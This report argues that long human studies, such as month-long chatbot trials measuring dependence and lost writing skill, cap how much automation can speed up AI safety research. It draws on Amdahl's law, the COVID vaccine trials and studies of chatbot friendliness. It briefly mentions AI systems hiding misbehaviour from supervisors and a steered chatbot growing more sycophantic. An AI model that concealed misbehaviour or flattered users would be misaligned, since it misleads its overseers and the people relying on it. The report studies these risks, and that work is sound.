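# Long-running human studies as a time limit on automated AI safety research

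## The argument and the terms it needs

AI safety research aims to find, measure or prevent harm from artificial-intelligence systems. Much of it concerns the systems themselves, such as whether a model follows instructions, hides what it is doing, or would help someone build a weapon. Part of it concerns the people who use them, such as whether someone who drafts every letter with a chatbot writes worse alone a year later, or whether someone who talks politics with one keeps the resulting opinions for more than a week. Capabilities research, the other large branch of AI research, aims to make AI systems more able or cheaper to run.

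AI systems now do a growing share of the work in AI research. One argument holds that this automation will speed up safety research less than it speeds up capabilities research, because some changes in people take months to appear and no amount of AI labour can make them appear sooner. No single published text seems to set out the whole argument, so this report reconstructs it from company reports, essays on automating research and the ordinary practice of human trials.

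### What automation multiplies

Research uses labour, computing power and calendar time. Labour is the thinking, coding, designing and analysing. Computing power, or compute, runs the experiments. Calendar time is the time that passes, however many people are working. If ten people work on the same day, they supply ten days of labour in one day of calendar time.

Automated research is research in which AI systems do most or all of the labour. Automation multiplies that labour because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes, many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, for as long as there is compute to run them. Adding copies does not add calendar time or compute, and if anything the copies compete for compute.

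When one input grows and the others stay fixed, the others come to limit the pace. One version of this is Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the time the remaining parts take. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude produced so much more code that human review became the constraint. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the more general expectation that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Steps that consist of waiting are among the hardest to automate.

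### How much of the research AI already does

Two laboratories have published figures on this, both self-reported. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measured the running time of its coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent time than human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly cautions that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's other data support this caution. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

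Anthropic grades its work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It placed none of the work it measured at AL5.

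Shares of work do not measure the speed of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and that worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, has made an outside estimate of that speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was quite uncertain about that figure. In informal polls, Anthropic's own staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a speed-up for one person does not mean an equal speed-up for the company. If the staff were even roughly right about themselves,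 most of the extra labour did not produce faster progress, as one would expect if other inputs limited the pace.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but defended them by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

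METR's estimate is also an estimate of capabilities. The argument needs a comparison with safety research, but data for that comparison are thin. Chan and colleagues list as an open question whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. The few numbers that exist do not obviously favour the argument. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research went to safety work, while the share was 12% for the research that AI itself carried out. These figures cover one week at one company and measure computing power, which a study of human users hardly needs.

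Sources define "AI R&D" differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, uses the term only for work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Chan and colleagues also include safety and security research, and Anthropic evidently does too, since it gives safety's share of the total. The 26% therefore does not measure capabilities research alone.

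### A trial, an exposure period and a follow-up

This section uses a hypothetical study to define its terms. Suppose researchers want to know whether daily use of a chatbot weakens people's ability to write a clear letter unaided. They recruit 400 adults who have never used one regularly and randomly assign each to one of two groups. For twelve weeks, one group uses a chatbot daily for all everyday writing, then stops using it for another twelve weeks. The other group writes as before throughout. Everyone writes a letter without help on the first day, at the end of week 12, and in week 24. Graders who do not know which group a letter came from mark all the letters.

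This is a randomised trial, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. If the researchers had instead compared people who already use chatbots with people who don't, they could not have told whether chatbots made people worse writers or worse writers were more likely to use them. People also change over half a year for other reasons, and the tails group shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

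Participants use the system during the first twelve weeks, called the exposure period. The next twelve weeks are the follow-up, and the researchers measure the outcome again at the end of it. This is a longitudinal study, meaning one that measures the same people repeatedly over weeks, months or years. Many longitudinal studies only observe people, without randomly assigning them to groups.

The exposure and follow-up periods are long for different reasons. Exposure has to last as long as the change takes to develop. If skill fades over two months, a trial that stops after one afternoon will find no effect, and that result won't rule one out. Follow-up has to last as long as an effect must persist for the researchers to call it "lasting". If the chatbot users write worse letters in week 12, they may be a little rusty and recover in days, or they may have lost a skill they will not easily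 regain. The week 12 letters would look the same in both cases, so the researchers need the week 24 letters to tell which happened.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument takes five premises.

1. Some safety questions are about changes in people that show only after weeks or months.
2. More research labour cannot shorten the exposure or the follow-up.
3. No faster substitute answers these questions well enough.
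4. Capabilities research faces no comparable wait.
5. Safety research as a whole needs these answers.

From these it follows that automation widens the gap between capabilities and safety.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about people. It is modest because "some" requires only a few such questions. It would be false if the effects of AI use all appeared either in the first session or never.

For a fixed study design, premise 2 looks close to a truism. A thousand automated researchers could write the letter-writing tasks in a minute and mark the letters within the hour, but week 24 would still come 24 weeks after the start. Marking is parallel work, which different workers can do at the same time, while the weeks of exposure and follow-up are serial and must come one after another. Researchers might find a different design that needs less waiting, and premise 3 is about whether they can.

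The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that no faster method can replace a long study. The possible substitutes are a larger trial over fewer weeks, an early marker (a quickly measured outcome that predicts a slow one) and simulated participants (AI models that answer as human participants would). Whether a substitute works well enough depends on the decision it will inform. A rough prediction might be enough to justify a warning to users but far from enough to justify a ban.

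Premise 4 compares safety research with capabilities research, which also has to wait for training runs and computing power. Chan and colleagues list compute bottlenecks among the factors that could dampen any acceleration. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

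A company can also impose a wait on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes a 14-day delay before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to work on the capabilities of future ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days. These delays are all shorter than the letter-writing trial, which has an 84-day exposure period followed by a follow-up. Even a 90-day delay would end in the first week of the follow-up.

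Under premise 5, the rest of safety research depends on answers to the human questions. It is the premise readers are most likely to accept without noticing. An answer can be worth having even if other work does not need it. For example, a team studying whether models deceive their supervisors can continue regardless of what the letters look like in week 24.

### A strong and a weak reading

"Automation widens the gap" can mean two things. On the strong reading, safety research as a whole falls behind capabilities research. On the weak reading, only the answers to the slow human questions arrive late, and the rest of safety research may keep pace or even gain. The weak reading needs premises 1 to 4. The strong reading also needs a demanding form of premise 5, in which waiting for the late answers delays other safety work or decisions on which that work depends.

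The strong reading is related to a better-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* considers a future in which AI labour massively accelerates capabilities while safety work stays "bottlenecked on slow, scarce humans". Unless safety needs only a little labour, he thinks, the humans will not have enough time. His answer is to automate safety work as well, starting with the research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) that experiments or formal proofs can check. This is a sound answer to a shortage of labour, but the human-study argument is about a shortage of calendar time. Even if Carlsmith's programme succeeded completely, excellent automated safety researchers would still have to wait for a study's week-24 results. The human-study argument is therefore narrower than his, but harder to answer for the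 questions it does cover.

Chan and colleagues come closer to the argument. They give two reasons for a lag. The first, which doesn't involve waiting, is that safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. The second is that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, and that understanding a new technology's effects already takes years. Their examples are displaced workers who must retrain and hasty regulation rather than trials, but the months a trial takes are part of those years. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to slow capabilities so that risk prevention can catch up. In effect, this would add calendar time, which automation does not.

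The invented trial illustrates the weak reading. The trial takes 24 weeks however many AI researchers work on it. At the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, models would make 24 weeks' worth of progress in that time. At METR's central estimate of twice that pace, they would make 48 weeks' worth, and at the ends of its range about 31 or 72. So although the trial takes no longer, the system it tested is further behind the newest one when the result comes in. How much this matters depends on whether newer systems affect people differently. If people get worse at writing letters because something else writes them, a system that writes better letters may change the result very little. But if the effect depends on how persuasive or companionable the system is, a finding about last year's model could mislead.

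## Which parts of a study more research labour can shorten

Under premise 2, extra research labour does not shorten a study's exposure or follow-up periods. How much the whole study can be shortened depends on how much of its calendar time falls outside those periods, and on how much of that time automation can remove.

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, published a toy model of research that extra people can only partly speed up. He supposed that aligning a highly capable AI would take 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four 25-year chunks, and no amount of help can shorten any of them.

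In Soares's model, an alignment project takes at least 25 years whether 200 or 20,000 people work on it, because some of the work comes in serial 25-year chunks that can't be divided among researchers. He used the model to argue against colleagues who advance capabilities a little in order to advance alignment a lot. If highly capable AI is 26 years away and their research brings it two years closer, only 24 years remain, which is too short for the 25-year chunks, even if the research also completes all 900 person-years of work that can be done in parallel. He made the numbers up and said that his real picture was more complex, but he expected serial time to be the scarce resource.

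By serial work he meant thinking, such as developing theories of minds and optimisation. He suspected that a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can finish it. He put observing how AI systems behave nearer the parallel end, since many people can observe at once. Many people can also observe at once in a trial of chatbot users, but each observation lasts as long as the participant takes to change.

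A system that thought thirty times as fast as a person would also get through 25 years of pure thought in ten months, but it could not speed up the participants in a trial. Waiting on human subjects is therefore a firmer limit than the one Soares described, though it applies to much less of the research.

### The arithmetic of a 52-week study

Amdahl's law puts a number on the limit. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and its usual modern form is

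S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s is.

Suppose the letter-writing trial takes 52 weeks from start to finish: 6 to design the study, 6 to get approval from an ethics committee, 4 to recruit participants, 12 for the exposure, 12 for the follow-up, and 12 to analyse the data and write the paper. These durations are invented, but what follows doesn't depend on their exact values. Exposure and follow-up take 24 weeks and everything else takes 28, so p is 28/52, or about 0.54.

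If automation makes all 28 of those weeks go ten times faster, they shrink to 2.8 and the study takes 26.8 weeks, 1.94 times as fast as before. With unlimited labour it takes 24 weeks, 2.17 times as fast. The first tenfold speedup saves 25.2 weeks, and any further speedup can save at most 2.8 more.

This calculation assumes that more labour would speed up approval and recruitment, which is optimistic. An ethics committee may meet only once a month, and recruitment depends on when volunteers respond. If those two steps take as long as before, tenfold labour speeds up only 18 weeks of the study, which then takes 35.8 weeks in total.

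| What speeds up | By how much | Length of study | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 52 weeks | 1 |
| Everything except exposure and follow-up | 2 times | 38 weeks | 1.37 |
| Everything except exposure and follow-up | 10 times | 26.8 weeks | 1.94 |
| Everything except exposure and follow-up | Without limit | 24 weeks | 2.17 |
| Only design, analysis and writing | 10 times | 35.8 weeks | 1.45 |
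| Only design, analysis and writing | Without limit | 34 weeks | 1.53 |

A study that ran 1.94 times as fast would roughly keep up with METR's central estimate for Anthropic's models, which is about twice the old pace. That speed assumes that automation makes everything around the waiting ten times as fast and that committees and volunteers also move faster. At three times the old pace, the top of METR's range, the study would fall behind with any amount of labour.

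The ceiling depends on how long the wait is. With a four-week exposure, no follow-up and the same 28 weeks of other work, tenfold labour would cut the study from 32 weeks to 6.8, making it 4.7 times faster. With a year of exposure and a year of follow-up, it would cut the study from 132 weeks to 106.8, making it only 1.24 times faster. Premise 2 therefore hardly constrains the shorter study, but the wait it describes accounts for almost all of the longer one.

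### Two chatbot trials and the age of the models in them

The longer randomised trials of chatbots so far resemble the four-week case. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had announced in May 2024. The paper, by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is dated 25 March 2025, so the model was a little over ten months old when outsiders could first read about its effects on these people, and the exposure took four weeks of that time.

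The second trial took longer to publish. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to versions of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Meta released that model in July 2024, and the paper came out about 17 months later, in December 2025. The four weeks of conversations took up roughly a twentieth of that time.

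These intervals overstate how long the studies lasted, since a team may start using a model months after its release. They do measure how out of date each model had become, and in both cases the exposure accounted for less than half of that time.

Part of the work was research labour. Kirk and colleagues wanted a chatbot whose friendliness they could adjust by degrees, so they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in a chosen direction when added to its internal activity. Before the main trial, they ran a separate experiment with 297 people to check that stronger steering made the model seem friendlier and that the model still made sense. Coding agents could do most of the first step faster, but the second step needed human participants, though only briefly.

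Researchers had already automated some of this labour in 2025, which leaves less of it to speed up in later studies. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues produced more than 300,000 messages, and the team used automated classifiers to find emotional cues in them. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score how 100 other models answered 100 test prompts.

Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day on it, or about two and a half hours over 28 days. A researcher could fit that into one afternoon, but that would be a different treatment, because the team wanted to know what happens to people who come back to a chatbot day after day. In the other trial, a further 1,506 people had one conversation with the AI, then waited a month, with no further sessions, before answering the closing questions.

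Research labour can reduce the harm a wait does without shortening it. Kirk and colleagues tested versions of Llama with different levels of friendliness, so they could place newer models on the same scale. They put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, where 0 is the unaltered Llama and 1 is the friendliest version in the trial. A reader can then look up what the trial found near that level, without waiting for a trial of each new model. This works only to the extent that friendliness captures whatever in a model affects people. A newer model could be equally friendly but far more persuasive, and the scale would not show the difference.

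### Studies side by side and studies in a chain

Amdahl's law here describes a single study. How extra labour affects a programme of many studies depends on whether the studies need each other's results.

Suppose a team wants to run four studies like the letter-writing trial, each on a separate question. With unlimited labour, it can run them all at once and finish in 24 weeks. Now suppose each study depends on the result of the one before. The first finds that daily chatbot use weakens people's writing. The second tests a chatbot that makes users write the first draft themselves, but this remedy fails, so the third tests another. That one works for adults, and the fourth checks whether it also works for teenagers. Even with unlimited labour, the four studies now take 96 weeks.

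Researchers have ways to shorten such a chain, most of which take labour. One is to guess the later questions and test them all in the first trial. Kirk and colleagues tested 20 combinations in a single four-week trial by crossing five levels of friendliness with two kinds of conversation topic and with whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. A more cautious team might have run several trials in turn. Fang and colleagues crossed three ways of talking with three kinds of task, for nine combinations. This method needs more participants, and it covers only the possibilities that someone thought of beforehand.

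A second way is to start each study when the previous one finishes its exposure, based on the week-12 letters alone. The four studies would then take 60 weeks instead of 96. Some of the later studies would be wasted because the effect they rest on turns out to have vanished by week 24. That loss is smaller when labour is cheap, although the participants' time costs as much as before.

The third way to save time is to avoid having to repeat a study. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could therefore explain some of the changes they saw over the four weeks. Ruling this out would take another trial with another four weeks of exposure. An automated reviewer that caught such a gap at the design stage would save more calendar time than an automated system that wrote up the results overnight.

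More labour can also keep results coming steadily. A team that started a new study every week would get a result every week from week 24 on, but each result would describe a model at least 24 weeks old. At 400 participants a study, the programme would need 20,800 volunteers a year, so it would probably run short of volunteers long before it ran short of researchers.

### What the COVID-19 vaccine trials compressed

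Medicine has much more experience than AI research with studies that must wait for people to react, and the COVID-19 vaccines are its most famous attempt to work faster. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how companies changed their methods under the federal programme of that name. GAO says a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer to develop. Moderna's took about eleven months, from the choice of its genetic sequence in January 2020 to emergency use authorisation in December.

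Much of the time saved came from shortening the gaps between steps. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* puts the time from fixing Moderna's sequence to dosing the first volunteer at 63 days. Officials at one company told GAO that they might normally spend six months reviewing mid-phase trial data before starting the final, large trial. In 2020, the company's human staff did this in three weeks, nearly nine times as fast.

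Companies also saved time by overlapping stages of testing. Trials normally proceed from a small first phase, which checks safety, to a large third phase, which tests whether the vaccine works. Every company that had begun a third phase by January 2021 did so before its first phase was complete. At least half of the companies also began testing in humans before they had finished certain animal studies. They could do this partly because the government carried much of the financial risk. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that more than $18 billion of public money went into developing and buying doses before the trials had ended. The government also backed six candidates at the same time, a large-scale version of the side-by-side arrangement.

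Organisation also helped. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes how a network to run the large trials went from an idea in April 2020 to an official part of the programme in May, largely by building on existing resources and using matching protocols across the trials.

One company told GAO that it had not taken the time to find the lowest dose that works, and so might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

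More research labour could do little to shorten the follow-up period in the COVID-19 vaccine trials. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021) advised companies that the final-phase data should include a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose. Medical Xpress (2020) quoted the same words from the guidance in October 2020. The guidance was not binding, but the data behind both December 2020 authorisations did include a median follow-up of about two months.

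Moderna and Pfizer had begun their final trials at the end of July, and each vaccine needed two doses three or four weeks apart. Medical Xpress pointed out that, under the advice, only the first few volunteers would complete the follow-up by the end of October, so a vaccine was unlikely to reach the market before the presidential election on 3 November, though Donald Trump had often suggested one might. Faster recruitment could have let the median volunteer finish sooner, but no sooner than about twelve or thirteen weeks after the trial began, which is the gap between doses plus the two months of follow-up.

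The FDA nevertheless chose the two-month period, and *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020), written by officials of its vaccines office, explains why. Harmful reactions that doctors plausibly link to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time for them to appear and for someone to examine them. Early antibodies peak within about four weeks, so short-lived protection might begin to fade in the second month. For a full licence the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data, and the makers of the shingles vaccine Shingrix followed their participants for a median of more than three years. In an emergency the FDA accepted less certainty in order to decide sooner, and expected the trials to continue after authorisation.

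The regulator could cut the vaccine follow-up to two months, a third of the usual minimum, because decades of earlier vaccines had shown when side effects appear. Extra labour did not shorten the follow-up. Researchers who study chatbots have no comparable record for dependence or lost skill. Until they have one, they would be guessing that two months is long enough, and building that record takes long studies.

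*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes a March 2020 proposal by Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith to replace the final phase of vaccine trials with a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. They suggested this could save months. A challenge trial removes the wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease by chance, but not the wait for late side effects. It is also hard to think of an equivalent for studying a skill that fades through disuse, because researchers can't quickly reproduce the effect of a year without writing letters.

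The vaccine programme moved about ten times faster than normal. Its twelve or thirteen weeks of dosing and follow-up make up only about 2.5% of a ten-year programme, so almost everything else could be shortened. Those weeks filled about a quarter of the eleven months that the faster programme took. In the letter-writing study, waiting fills 46% of the time before any speedup, so by Amdahl's law the study can be made only about twice as fast.

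### How much of the delay is institutional

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei speculated that clinical trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects that he conflates the chance that a drug works with the time a trial needs to produce its data. AI may well raise that chance, but better drug design doesn't shorten the time patients take to respond to a drug or develop side effects.

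Her best evidence comes from drug trials for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, and 83.7% of its final-phase trials succeed, against about 57.8% for diseases in general. The trials still typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because they have to show that the drug reduces fractures, which are rare. Automated researchers, however capable and confident in a drug, would also need large, long trials to show this.

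The usual reply is that most of the delay in medicine comes from institutions, which can change, and Teslo largely agrees. In Australia most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. In the United States the regulator also reviews the plan. Teslo reports that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast, although her source is informal interviews with industry leaders. The three-week data review in 2020 is better evidence that institutional delays can be shortened, because a company removed most of a delay once it had a reason to. Teslo concludes that AI can help at the margins, by drafting submissions and matching patients to trials, and that the rest of the improvement has to come from reform.

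Amodei's considered view is closer to hers than the interview suggests. In an October 2024 essay, he rejected the idea that real-world data and social factors would leave better-than-human intelligence with little to add, as well as the opposite extreme. He expected a messy mixture that varies by task, and proposed asking what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are and which other factors become limiting when intelligence is plentiful.

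The dispute over how much institutions can speed up matters less for a trial of chatbot users than for a drug trial. A chatbot trial needs no refrigerated shipping and usually needs approval from an ethics committee rather than a drug regulator. A company that runs a popular chatbot could probably recruit volunteers from its own users within days. In the 52-week example, a tenfold speedup in institutions would shorten the study by nine weeks, from 35.8 to 26.8. It would not shorten the 24 weeks of exposure and follow-up.

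Teslo also argues that the length of trials affects which questions people choose to work on, a point that carries over to AI safety. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, which she attributes mainly to the cost of proving that such drugs prevent fractures. She cites a 2015 analysis of cancer research that estimated that each year cut from the time to market raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

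Automation could push safety researchers in the same direction. Suppose one team runs the letter-writing trial and another studies what a chatbot does to people in a single session, which needs the same 28 weeks of surrounding work but almost no waiting. Before automation, the trial takes 1.9 times as long as the single-session study. Once all the surrounding work goes ten times faster, the trial takes 26.8 weeks and the single-session study takes 2.8, so the trial takes nearly ten times as long. Both studies finish sooner than before, but a researcher who has to show results by the end of the year now has a much stronger reason to choose the single-session study.

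## Dependence on AI: what a month of use showed that one session did not

A researcher who needed results by the end of the year could study dependence on chatbots in single sessions. But if premise 1 is true, and some changes in people appear only after weeks or months, single sessions could miss them. Dependence is a good test of the premise because one team ran both a one-session trial and a four-week trial of the same chatbot between April and June 2025.

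### Heavy use, habit, enjoyment and dependence

Dependence is a continued or growing desire for a system, or difficulty doing without it, that the benefit to the user does not explain. A translator who keeps a chatbot open eight hours a day uses it heavily, but the work explains the use. Someone who plans each day with a chatbot but doesn't miss it on holiday only has a habit. Someone who goes back to a chatbot because they enjoy chatting to it is like a person who reads a lot of novels. A log of hours could look the same for any of these people as for someone who was dependent, so researchers have to measure something besides hours.

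Kirk and colleagues based their measure on addiction research, which separates "liking", the pleasure of an experience while it lasts, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually move together, but a long-time smoker may get little pleasure from a cigarette and still crave the next one. Wanting that grows while liking shrinks is a warning sign of dependence but not proof of it, because the excitement of a good marriage also wears off while the attachment deepens. The team therefore also checked whether people who kept wanting the chatbot were benefiting from it.

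Part of premise 1 follows from the definition of dependence. A desire cannot continue or grow within one session, so a single session cannot show dependence directly, although it might start dependence or contain a clue to it. How long dependence takes to develop is an empirical question. If it takes three days, waiting for it hardly slows research.

### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that jokes, says it has feelings and experiences of its own, and takes a personal interest in the user.

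The researchers set how relationship-seeking the model was with the steering vector described earlier, which they trained for Llama-3.1-70B on about 16,000 AI-generated examples. Each example paired a friendly, relationship-seeking reply with a cold, relationship-avoiding one. They multiplied the vector by a number between −1 and +1 and added it at the model's 31st layer. Positive numbers made friendly replies more likely, negative numbers made cold ones more likely, and numbers further from zero had a stronger effect.

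Steering a model is more complicated than giving it a written instruction to be friendly, but users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

The dial changed more than friendliness. On tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the model's score rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, though the trials used a somewhat narrower range of settings. Participants may have been responding partly to the chatbot agreeing with them.

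In the four-week trial, each of the 2,028 participants kept one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) throughout. Half talked about their own feelings and relationships, and the other half debated UK policy. After every conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how engaging and how likeable the chatbot was, and each Friday they filled in a longer questionnaire.

The team paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so daily attendance was not evidence that they wanted to talk to the chatbot. To measure wanting, the team asked participants each Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which it calls separation distress. At the end of the study, the team asked them how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot.

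### Liking faded and wanting did not

In the first session, participants rated the friendly chatbots (settings above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the friendly chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, and the other half from people getting used to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19.

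Over the month, separation distress averaged about 6 points higher with friendly chatbots than with cold ones. It rose by 1.92 points a week across all settings, and faster at the friendlier ones. People also felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and the decline was also faster at the friendlier settings. By the end, users of friendly chatbots rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.83 points higher than users of cold ones did.

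The rise in distress is the weaker part of this evidence. It came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and they rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". A high rating in week four could reflect a desire that had built up over the month, or ordinary sadness about an ending, which a shorter trial would also have produced in its last week.

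Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at +0.5 rather than at the strongest setting. The team placed the median model released in 2025 not far below +0.5.

Benefits do not seem to explain why people wanted the friendly chatbots. These chatbots improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, by about 2.5 points, but the effect shrank over the month. Participants did not find them more helpful than cold ones. At the end of the month, the two groups scored about the same on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing. People who talked about their feelings ended with very slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

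Averages can hide differences between people, so the team also fitted separate trend lines to each person's liking and wanting. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more and wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the team treats as a sign of dependency forming.

The 23.0% figure is easy to overinterpret because the classification uses only the direction of each line, so someone whose distress rose by a point or two counts the same as someone who badly missed the chatbot. The figure also includes users of the cold chatbots. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. Between people who discussed their feelings with a friendly chatbot and people who debated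 policy with a cold one, the difference was about 9 points, or one more person in every 11.

### The same chatbot, used once

The 1,506 people in the one-session trial came from the same pool as those in the four-week trial and got the same range of settings. When they returned about a month later, the friendly settings had raised their intention to seek AI companionship by only 1.29 points relative to the cold ones, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the four-week trial, the difference was 5.83 points.

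Beliefs about AI consciousness followed the same pattern. After four weeks, users of friendly chatbots were more inclined than users of cold ones to say that AI systems really are conscious, feel emotions or are aware of themselves. The gap was 4.93 points, compared with 0.88 after one session, which was again indistinguishable from zero. Kirk and colleagues infer that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one chatbot to AI systems as a whole. Even after four weeks, most participants thought AI is not truly conscious.

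In the goodbye task, the team told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After four weeks, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the one-session group did. The chatbot's friendliness affected this choice only in the four-week trial.

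Participants were randomly assigned to a setting within each trial, so 5.83 and 1.29 are both sound estimates of how friendliness affected the people in those trials. But they were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, which weakens the comparison between the two. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be keener on chatbots to begin with, and friendliness may affect them differently.

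The other flaw is that the two groups answered the questions about companionship and consciousness at different times. The four-week group answered on the day of their last conversation, while the one-session group answered a month after theirs. An effect that appeared after one session and faded within two weeks would produce the same results. The goodbye task doesn't have this problem because both groups did it straight after a conversation. To separate the effect of repeated use from that of a recent conversation on the other questions, the study would also have to question the one-session group on the day of their session and the four-week group a month after they stopped. The first wouldn't lengthen the trial, but the second would double its length.

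Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, so the team had to use one that anyone can download, and they describe it as several orders of magnitude smaller than the most advanced systems. A more capable chatbot might hold people's interest for longer, and their liking for it would then fade more slowly than it did in this study.

### What other trials found

The trial by Fang and colleagues, with 981 ChatGPT users over 28 days, also measured emotional dependence directly and separately from problematic use. The first version of the paper reported that some ways of talking to the chatbot had different effects from others. The revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot still tended to be lonelier, socialise less and score higher on dependence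 and problematic use, but this is a correlation.

The causation behind that correlation could run either way, because lonely people may seek out chatbots more. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the associations are also small.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same 981 people, reports a change that the four main outcomes did not capture. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned daily conversations about personal matters, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics. Because the topics were assigned at random, this is better evidence than the correlation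 with time spent. It is still a stated preference, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and people can prefer to confide in a chatbot without being dependent on it.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial was the only one of these to compare a chatbot with a different activity. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, they found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

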